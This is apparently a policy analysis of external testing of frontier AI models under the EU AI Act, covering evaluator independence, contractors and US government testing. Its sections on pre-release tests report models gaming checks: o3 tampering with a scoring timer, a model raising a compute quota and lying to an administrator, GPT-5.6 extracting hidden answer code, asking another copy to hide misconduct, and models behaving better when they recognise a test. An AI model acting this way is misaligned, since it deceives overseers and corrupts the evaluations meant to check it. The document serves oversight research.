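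The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard requires an evaluator to disclose if a competitor owns it, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. He also notes that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

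He illustrates the problem with an invented man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father, whom they had asked to invest in the company, funds the organisation through his charity. While the man is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus shares. The story is exaggerated and isn't evidence that any real evaluator has behaved this way. The job offer is its most realistic part, since people who can test frontier models have the skills that developers recruit for. A ban on job talks during an evaluation, and for some months afterwards, would be an easy remedy.

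Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't stop developers from using future access as leverage. Even an evaluator that charges nothing, such as a publicly funded university laboratory, may need a developer's goodwill to test its next model.

### What the AI Office proposed

The AI Office announced a workshop on 12 June 2026 and gave experts nine days to apply. According to the European Commission, it looked for experience in evaluating general-purpose models, a record of influential work on AI governance, or both. It selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the online workshop on 15 July, where the Office presented its proposal. A written report followed on 21 October.

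The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* aims to establish a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. A qualified evaluator must have expertise in the risk itself and the skills to assess systemic risk in a model. Independence means freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

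The two kinds of expertise are easy to confuse. A virologist can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, but may not know how to get the best instructions out of the model. If the virologist asks once, in plain words, and gets a poor answer, the test shows little about what a patient attacker could obtain. Government institutes have started to write down how to test models better. In July 2026 an international network that includes the EU issued guidance for third-party evaluators, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities.

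The three kinds of influence can also occur separately. A developer with a seat on the evaluator's board has managerial influence. A developer that provides most of the evaluator's income has financial influence, even without a board seat. A developer has operational influence if, for example, the evaluator needs the developer's engineers to run its tests, since those engineers can then decide which tests finish on time.

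Participants suggested clarifications to the scoring system and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Commission describes the feedback as positive, with some questions and concerns, which the Office answered at the workshop and in its report. This is modest evidence of support, because the Office chose the participants and wrote the summary, and some participants may be scored under the system they commented on.

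The Office wants to develop and communicate "(parts of)" the system, so it may keep some of it private. This could be justified, because an evaluator that knew every threshold could move a payment from December to January to stay below one. But evaluators need to know the main limits in advance, because an organisation can't find new customers in the four weeks between a developer's call and the start of the tests.

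### Scoring an invented evaluator

A hypothetical evaluator tests models for cyber offence. Of its €4 million income last year, €3 million came from one developer and €1 million from a foundation. The scores, pass marks and income limits below are also hypothetical and are not the AI Office's.

| Criterion | Facts | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Six staff have long experience in computer security. | 4 |
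| Evaluation skills | The team has tested frontier models for five years. | 4 |
| Management independence | The developer has no shares and no seat on the board. | 4 |
| Financial independence | The developer provides 75% of the income. | 0 |
| Operational independence | The tests run on the developer's servers, but with the evaluator's own software. | 3 |

The evaluator scores 15 out of 20, or 75%. If it only needs 70% overall, it passes, because its qualifications make up for its limited independence. If it needs 60% in both categories, it narrowly fails, because it gets full marks for qualification but only 7 out of 12, or 58%, for independence. If it needs at least 2 points on every criterion, it clearly fails.

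How the scores are combined can therefore matter more than the scores themselves. A single total is the worst of the three methods, because expertise does not cancel out a conflict of interest. If anything, expertise makes an evaluator with a motive to please its customer better at writing a reassuring report.

The period also matters. If the same evaluator earned €1 million of its €4 million from the developer in each of the two previous years, the developer's share over three years is:

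(1 + 1 + 3) / 12 = 42%

A three-year average is fairer than a single-year figure to an evaluator that happens to win one large contract, but it is slower to show when an evaluator has become dependent. The Office should therefore look at both.

Suppose the limit is 25% of one year's income. To keep its €3 million contract, the evaluator would have to raise its other income from €1 million to €9 million, for a total of €12 million, which few small organisations could manage. Otherwise it would have to cut its work for the developer to about €330,000, which would probably mean dismissing most of the team that does the testing.

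The evaluator could instead work for five developers, each providing 20% of its income. It would then meet the limit and could afford to lose any one customer. But all its money would still come from the industry, and a harsh report on one developer could discourage the other four from hiring it. A limit per customer therefore protects the evaluator better against one displeased customer than against a reputation for being difficult.

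### How much a score would count

The report sets out the Office's current views, which "may be subject to change" as the field develops. It is not a law and doesn't amend the Code, and a provider can't be fined merely for hiring an evaluator with a low score. The AI Act has no accreditation scheme for these evaluators, so a high score doesn't give an evaluator legal authorisation to test models.

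The score could still considerably influence companies that have signed the Code. A signatory that hires the hypothetical evaluator can expect the Office to ask why, and may have to explain how it dealt with the financial dependence. If the dispute reached the Court of Justice, the judges would apply the Act and could disregard the score.

The Commission's page links external evaluators to Article 55(1)(b) of the Act and adds that the Code specifies their role. But the article doesn't mention them, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code can object if the Office treats a low score as a sign of a breach. The provider would find it harder to object if it had cited the evaluator's findings as its main evidence of safety, because the Office can always ask how reliable that evidence is.

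The criteria apply only to evaluators that providers engage. When announcing the workshop, the Commission excluded the scientific panel and the experts it appoints itself, who fall under separate rules.

### Who can test for the AI Office

The Office also needs people who don't work for the provider, and its own evaluation unit is small, with 36 staff in July 2026. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

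#### Contractors

In spring 2025 the Commission opened a tender for technical help with AI safety. The EU AI Act Newsletter gives its value as €9,080,000. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the official notice, divides the work into six lots:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
2. cyber offence
3. loss of control
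4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks
6. software and cloud infrastructure for testing models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

For the first five, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to model how harm could happen and to set thresholds. They also develop tests that the Commission keeps private, adapt existing public tests, write a standard procedure for assessing risks and brief the Office on new developments. The private tests are perhaps the most valuable of these, because a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen.

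The Office can also order complex evaluations at short notice, such as attacks on a model's safeguards or an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. The tender opened in spring 2025 and at least one of the projects began in January 2026, so a new tender for each worrying model would take too long when a launch is weeks away.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium for the CBRN lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. Over three years, the consortium will give the Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will attack models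 to find weaknesses.

The consultancy Technopolis Group won the contract for work on sociotechnical risks, which runs until the end of 2028. It works with the research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had already helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, so it should know the rules well, but it may be less willing than a newcomer to point out their faults.

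If the six lots were equal and each ran for three years, the budget would come to:

€9.08 million / (6 × 3) ≈ €500,000 per lot per year

The money has to cover workshops, new tests, monitoring and evaluations on demand. It might pay for a small specialist team, but probably not for several large studies a year, so the Office would have to reserve its contractors for the models that concern it most.

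A contractor may also want to test models for developers. The Office should then make sure that the people who write its private tests don't take part in that work, because they would know the questions. When the Office checks a provider's evidence, it would also have to take care not to rely on a contractor to judge that contractor's own earlier work.

#### The scientific panel

The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel to evaluate a model on its behalf. In its call for members, the Commission sought expertise in general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, at what the Commission counts as its second regular meeting.

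The regulation on the panel, published on EUR-Lex, requires a decision by at least a simple majority to issue a formal alert about a model. This protects providers from one expert's private campaign, but reaching a decision takes time, which is a drawback if the panel hears of a problem shortly before a launch.

SpringLex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* bars members from working for a provider or having a contract with one during their term, and requires them to declare their interests. On paper, this is much stricter than any limit on an evaluator's share of income, since a single small contract excludes someone. Read literally, however, the rule covers only the member's own contracts. An employee of the invented evaluator has no contract with the developer, although the developer indirectly pays three quarters of her salary. She would have to declare this, and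 the Commission should then keep her away from that developer's models.

#### The network of evaluators

The Network of Evaluators is closer to a list of contacts than a standing team. Its members are organisations and individuals that took part in a workshop in December 2024 or April 2025 and agreed to join. They include research institutions, companies and public bodies. More than 70 organisations attended the first workshop, according to the European Commission.

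For the second workshop, on 28 April 2025, organisations submitted recent evaluations, and independent reviewers compared them with quality criteria drawn from the Act and the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the Commission had told EU lawmakers these reviews would inform its implementing rules. At the time, the Commission planned no more such workshops.

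Bertuzzi noted that peer review might add to developers' worries about confidentiality. This is reasonable if a reviewer works for a competitor and the evaluation describes an unreleased model. But organisations chose which evaluations to submit, and a developer can restrict what its evaluator shares. Peer review is also one of the few ways to find out whether an evaluator is any good. It can reveal problems that a CV listing past testing work would not, such as a software error that made half the tests fail.

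### Would strict rules leave too few evaluators?

The people best qualified to evaluate a model are often the least independent of its developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, points out that developers' own teams have deep knowledge of their systems. It values outside assessors for their independent methods, specialist skills and fresh perspective, but as a complement to internal work. Someone who leaves a developer to become an evaluator brings some of that inside knowledge, but may also own shares in the company, have friends there and hope to return. A strict independence rule would exclude such people for years.

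The effect on supply depends on how many tests developers need. Take ten providers, the middle of the range that the safety chapter's drafters assumed, and suppose each releases two models a year that need outside tests for all four of the Code's main risks:

10 × 2 × 4 = 80 evaluations a year

If each evaluation occupies a team for 40 business days, half for preparation and half for testing, one team can do about five a year. The industry would then need 16 teams, or four for each risk, to do 80 evaluations a year. The 19 organisations at the workshop could just about supply these teams if each had one suitable team. If independence rules excluded nine of the organisations, the other ten could do only 50 of the 80 evaluations.

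This rough estimate could be wrong in either direction. The Code's exception for models similar to safe ones would reduce demand, and a large evaluator can have several teams. But some of the 19 may do policy work rather than testing, a cyber team can't take over a biology test, and developers often launch at the same time. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants each company to embed several evaluation organisations, which would increase demand, and its conditions on ownership and other business would reduce supply.

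British procurement records suggest that the shortage depends on the speciality. The UK institute received 18 bids for a contract to help evaluate models' cyber and autonomous capabilities, though some of the bidders may have been weak, according to Find Tender's 2025 notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. In the same year, the institute awarded SaferAI, without a competition, a contract worth up to £64,000 to review its risk assessment methods, because it believed only one supplier could do the work (Find Tender, *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*).

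SaferAI is also a partner in the AI Office's CBRN consortium. Another partner, SecureBio, previously won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). If the same few specialists work for three governments, they may have little time left for developers, however independent they are.

An overly strict rule could also defeat its purpose, because a signatory that searches properly but appoints no qualified evaluator may release its model without an external test. If the AI Office rejected the hypothetical evaluator and no other was available, nobody outside the company would test the model for cyber offence. An evaluator that depends on the developer for 75% of its income is a poor check, but it may still report a serious flaw, especially if it can publish its findings without the developer's consent.

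For this reason, a graded score works better than a ban for conflicts of interest that arise from an evaluator's income. The Office could accept the evaluator's findings as weaker evidence and ask for the raw results, or have a contractor repeat a few of the tests. The Office can ban some other conflicts outright and at once, because doing so would drive almost no evaluators out of the field. An evaluator can refuse a bonus for good results, and its staff can sell their shares in the developer.

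It could then tighten the limit on income as the market grows. The Commission has promised support for a European evaluation capacity in 2027, and public money would give evaluators a customer that doesn't need a model to pass. Until then, the Office could ask developers to sign contracts that cover several releases and that they can't cancel over an unwelcome finding. In the example at the start of this section, guaranteeing the next ten tests would remove the €1.5 million penalty for a harsh report, although the developer could still retaliate by not renewing the contract.

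## Tests before release by METR and government institutes

A contract for ten tests would make an evaluator more independent, but it would not give the evaluator more time with each model or deeper access to it. Published tests show how much time and access evaluators have had. They also help readers judge whether outside testing delays releases and whether it finds problems that developers miss.

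Much of the public evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit that tested OpenAI's o3. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve covered models from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose to cooperate. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. METR accepts no payment for this work, so it would not lose fees by publishing a harsh report, although companies do give it free use of their models.

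### o3 and o4-mini, April 2025

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report published with the models, METR's work took 15 days. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* gives three weeks, which would match if OpenAI counted only working days. Both periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the Code of Practice later gave as an example.

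METR tested earlier checkpoints (versions saved before the final one), so its results may not hold exactly for the models that OpenAI launched. OpenAI shared some, but not all, of its internal test results with METR and helped METR interpret them. The system card does not mention OpenAI refusing any request for access.

METR gave o3 and o4-mini tasks to complete on their own and estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can finish with 50% reliability. METR measured a task's length by the time a person needs to do it. The time horizon was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, both longer than METR had expected from the trend in earlier models.

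METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts, and scored successful cheating as zero. In one task, the model had to make code run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, it tampered with the scoring program instead, for example by replacing the timer so that it recorded an impossibly short time. If that was the true rate, an evaluator who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing no tampering.

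METR did not think that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it argued that outsiders who test a model only after training can give limited assurances. It saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but said that sandbagging might not be visible there and that finding it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning.

Two other organisations tested the models for OpenAI. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave a model 100 computing credits for an urgent job and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 and lied when an administrator asked about it. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 on 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 23 but none of the four hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

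### GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026

Fourteen months later METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models that OpenAI was about to launch. METR had API access to the final model, to its raw chain of thought and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails (METR, 2026). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risks and told METR about incidents during its internal use of the model. This was more access and information than METR had described for o3. METR's GPT-5 test in 2025 fell between the two. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used another AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, and OpenAI filled in a checklist meant to show that the results were not misleading.

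METR tested GPT-5.6 on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed how METR would check the final one.

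The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

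METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. This may well be right, but METR's own measurement had failed, so it had to base the conclusion partly on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it.

OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's text before publication. METR understood that the team would check only for confidential information, and reports that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The Code does not solve this problem, because its publication rules apply to tests after release.

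### The tests compared

| Model and tester | Time | Access | Finding | Recorded effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, METR, 2025 | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints, some internal results | Time horizon of about 1.5 hours for o3; cheating in about 1% of attempts | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo and UK AISI, 2025 | A week or less | Access before release | Apollo worried that awareness of the test explained the low deception rate | None |
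| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, 2026 | Not stated | API, version without guardrails, chain of thought, incident reports | No reliable time horizon; record rate of cheating | None |
| GPT-5.6, US government, 2026 | Part of about two weeks | Not published | Not published | Wide release followed the tests |

The row on Claude Sonnet 4.5 draws on *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), and the last row draws on news reports.

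### Did the outsiders find what developers had missed?

METR and the government institutes found things worth knowing, but it is harder to show that the developers would have missed them. In its system card, OpenAI credits METR with finding that o3 tampered with its timer, but does not mention whether its own testers had already noticed such behaviour. With GPT-5.6, some of the most worrying evidence came from OpenAI itself, including cases in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured by OpenAI's openness about these incidents, because a company that catches and reports minor misconduct is more likely to catch something worse.

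The evidence on safeguards is better. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues cite this work as a case where results from outside evaluators helped companies improve their safeguards.

Outsiders can also disagree with a developer about what its evidence proves. In early 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR reviewed an argument rather than testing a model before launch, but a signatory's Model Report contains the same kind of argument. In the GPT-5.6 case, a less scrupulous tester could have published only the 11.3-hour figure.

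A developer could, with little extra work, send its own findings to the AI Office in a sealed file before seeing the evaluator's report. Officials could then compare the two lists and count the problems that only one side had found.

### What each level of access reveals

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which adds to the one before. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it.

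| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What evaluators can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | API, checkpoints, versions that don't refuse, chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses, and whether a bad answer comes from a refusal or a lack of ability |
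| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, probabilities of each output, the filters' responses | Tool settings, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Abilities that only retraining brings out, rare outputs, gaps in the filters |
| AL3 | Activations and other internals, retraining towards any goal, the filters themselves | Contents of the training data, full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Possible signs of sandbagging inside the model, and errors in the developer's own tests |

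The output probabilities in AL2 may sound like a minor addition, but they can save an enormous amount of testing. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with AL1 access has to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it, since:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

With AL2 access, an evaluator can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular dangerous answer by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. This takes one pass through the model. It works only for answers the evaluator has already thought of, so it doesn't replace open-ended testing.

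Deeper access puts some of the developer's secrets at risk. An evaluator who sees output probabilities can work out details of the model's size and design, and a leaked list of ways round the filters would help criminals. But developers can provide AL2 and much of AL3 through an API while keeping the weights on their own servers. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, which have offered most of its parts at some point. The researchers know of no outside evaluator that has tested a closed model with AL3 access.

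The paper equates AL1 with "best practice" under the Code and treats it as the minimum for signatories. This is the paper's own interpretation of the word "appropriate", and it only partly matches what companies have done. Access to GPT-5.6 Sol was close to AL1, but evaluators of o3 had less time than AL1 specifies, as did those of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, who had about a week. If best practice means what companies actually do, 20 business days was not yet best practice when the paper came out in January 2026.

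A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but it rarely leaves time to design new tests, fix broken ones or repeat any. During a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, leaving the evaluator with results for a version that nobody will use.

### When the model recognises the test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere. Models can often pick up clues that they are being tested, such as an oddly tidy company network or a task with an obvious temptation. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide an ability.

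Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion r of real situations, recognises a proportion a of the tests and always behaves well in those. The evaluator then measures:

measured rate = (1 − a) × r

If a model misbehaves 10% of the time but recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in those, the evaluator measures a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 × 10% = 2%. A model that recognises no tests and misbehaves 2% of the time gives the same result. More runs make the 2% estimate more precise but don't distinguish the two cases, because they don't reveal what share of the tests the model recognises.

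Apollo had this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which deceived its testers less often than expected. The model may have been more honest, or it may have detected that it was being tested. Testers can check the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but this is far from foolproof because a model can detect a test without mentioning it there.

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but it doesn't say how often. Its figures on cheating measure a related effect, since a model that searches for hidden test code has apparently inferred that its answer will be scored. Those attempts raised the estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270. Here awareness of the test would have inflated the result, whereas a sandbagging model would lower it. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness simply by assuming that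 the model is somewhat more dangerous than measured.

METR expects to worry more if the next models show far fewer bad tendencies than GPT-5.6, because training may have taught them to evade detection. It thinks a traditional test before release can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Records of how a model behaves in ordinary work are especially valuable, because that work looks less like a test. One way to get these records is to give evaluators employee-like access for several months.

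### The American agreements

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

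The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Most of the results are not public, so outsiders can't check how thorough the tests were.

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June, President Trump then ordered officials to design a broader voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners". The public may have to wait longer than 30 days because the release to partners comes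 first.

A May draft had allowed up to 90 days for this period, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 20 business days in the EU's Code come to 28 calendar days, close to the American maximum.

Companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the framework, but the government did not publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). It was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer that wasn't at the meeting can't tell whether its next model will qualify. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

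On 29 September six companies also signed a White House accord on AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It calls for independent audits and strong internal controls, but the American approach is still self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Legal force in the US and the EU

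On paper, a developer can stay out of the American framework without breaking any of its rules, and the order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance. The EU, by contrast, requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and a provider that refuses the Commission access to a model on the market risks a fine.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned OpenAI's chief executive,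 Sam Altman, not to release the model to the public without agencies' approval.

A White House official later said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This accurately describes the order, but a company that had just seen a competitor lose its market under export controls had good reason to treat the request as more than advice. The EU has weaker powers in the days before a launch, though they come with published conditions, a right to reply and possible court review.

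### Why do companies accept these tests?

Companies have several plausible reasons to welcome CAISI but object to the Commission's rules, most obviously that CAISI can't fine them. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly preferred the British institute for much the same reason. A poor result in a CAISI test normally leads to a discussion of safeguards, but the Commission can use one as evidence in a case.

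Companies also have more say over the terms of testing with CAISI than with the Commission. They negotiate their agreements with CAISI, and the June order requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property, including against insiders. The Commission sets the terms of access by decision, and its rules on experts' security are rather vague. American agencies also have classified knowledge of real attackers, which may make their tests more useful to a company than another public benchmark.

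Pressure also helps explain OpenAI's cooperation in June. Altman told staff that the staggered launch was "not our preferred long term model", so the cooperation is poor evidence that the company was happy with the arrangement.

Under the agreements, companies regularly give American officials versions of their models with the safeguards removed, so they can't easily argue that such access is too dangerous in principle. They can still dispute who should get it and how it should be secured. The agreements don't weaken their objection to handing over weights and source code, because CAISI's announcement mentions neither.

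### Do the tests delay releases?

METR's tests have not visibly delayed a launch. Its 15 days of testing o3 ended in time for the launch in April 2025, and OpenAI's system card mentions no postponement. METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, a day after news of the limited rollout and after the government had already intervened. The tests may still have caused delays that nobody recorded, for instance if a company planned its launch around them.

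GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of a delay. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the launch in June while officials reviewed security risks. In a memo on 25 June, Altman said he hoped for a wide release a couple of weeks later, and it came on 9 July. Between those dates, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

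The testing itself probably took less than those two weeks, because officials and the company also held meetings and Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant agency had approved the model. The timing did more harm than the length. OpenAI had shown the government the model's abilities earlier, but the request to limit the launch came when the company was nearly ready. Two weeks of tests in May might not have delayed the launch at all, just as early planning kept outside tests from delaying the invented company's launch.

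The industry's claim is therefore partly right. A government that adds tests at the last minute can delay a launch, and the push to cut the American period from 90 days to 14 suggests that companies take such delays seriously. But the documented case comes from a voluntary system without public criteria, so it is weak evidence against tests with a known timetable.

#### Late launches in Europe

Companies have sometimes launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere for reasons other than the AI Act. Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in 2023 after the Irish data protection authority raised questions about privacy. In 2024 Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Both delays began before the AI Act's duties for model providers started to apply in August 2025.

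In June 2026 Europeans lost access to two of the most capable models on the market because of an American export control. A company that believes the AI Act has delayed one of its models since August 2025 could make a much stronger case by publishing the dates when the model was ready, when the European tests ended and when the model launched elsewhere.

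## Mythos 5 and the plan to test models before they enter the EU market

Mythos 5, one of the two models that Europeans lost access to in June, is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, so Anthropic reserves it for selected partners. The Commission had been trying since the spring to get a Mythos model for ENISA but succeeded only in September, three months after those partners got access. For most of that time, the Commission had no power to demand it.

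### Anthropic chooses its partners

Anthropic presented the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and judged it too dangerous for public access, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It instead offered the model through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use it for defensive purposes only. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that more than forty organisations took part at the start, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation.

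In its first month in the programme, the model found over 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. It wrote a working attack on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases, according to The Next Web. European banks and governments use much of the affected software, but no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states therefore demanded access.

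### Five months of talks

EU officials met Anthropic about Mythos on 15 April, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. By 4 May the company had briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities and risks (Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026) quotes the commissioner). Officials learn from a briefing what the company has found, but they can't check those findings without access to the model.

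The European Parliament also applied pressure. Thirty members from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, asking for ENISA to be given access. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined because of the short notice. It appeared before the committee on 14 July, when members questioned it about American control over access to frontier models, as White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

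Anthropic made its offer after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA would join Project Glasswing as the first EU agency to get Mythos (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). Before the two sides agreed terms, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to partners and Fable 5, the same model with more restrictions, to the public. Three days later the US government ordered both offline because of a claimed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). Even Anthropic's employees outside the United States could not use the models.

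The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The next day the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). But some articles from June and July, including one by Bertuzzi, reported that ENISA already had access. The reporters had probably taken the invitation to mean access.

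On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber, as Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

### What ENISA received

Anthropic gave ENISA access voluntarily. Regnier credited a "constructive collaboration" with the company, and nobody has reported a formal decision by the Commission. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* and BDM both mistakenly present the tests as an application of Article 55 of the AI Act, which they describe as a power to examine models. Article 55 sets out providers' duties, while Article 92 gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access.

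If ENISA found something alarming, the Commission couldn't demand that Anthropic reduce the risk on the basis of ENISA's tests alone. It would have to rely on the company's cooperation or repeat the decisive tests under Article 92.

Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA received for the tests, so outsiders cannot tell how many safeguards were switched on. Regnier's statement included no test plan, end date or results.

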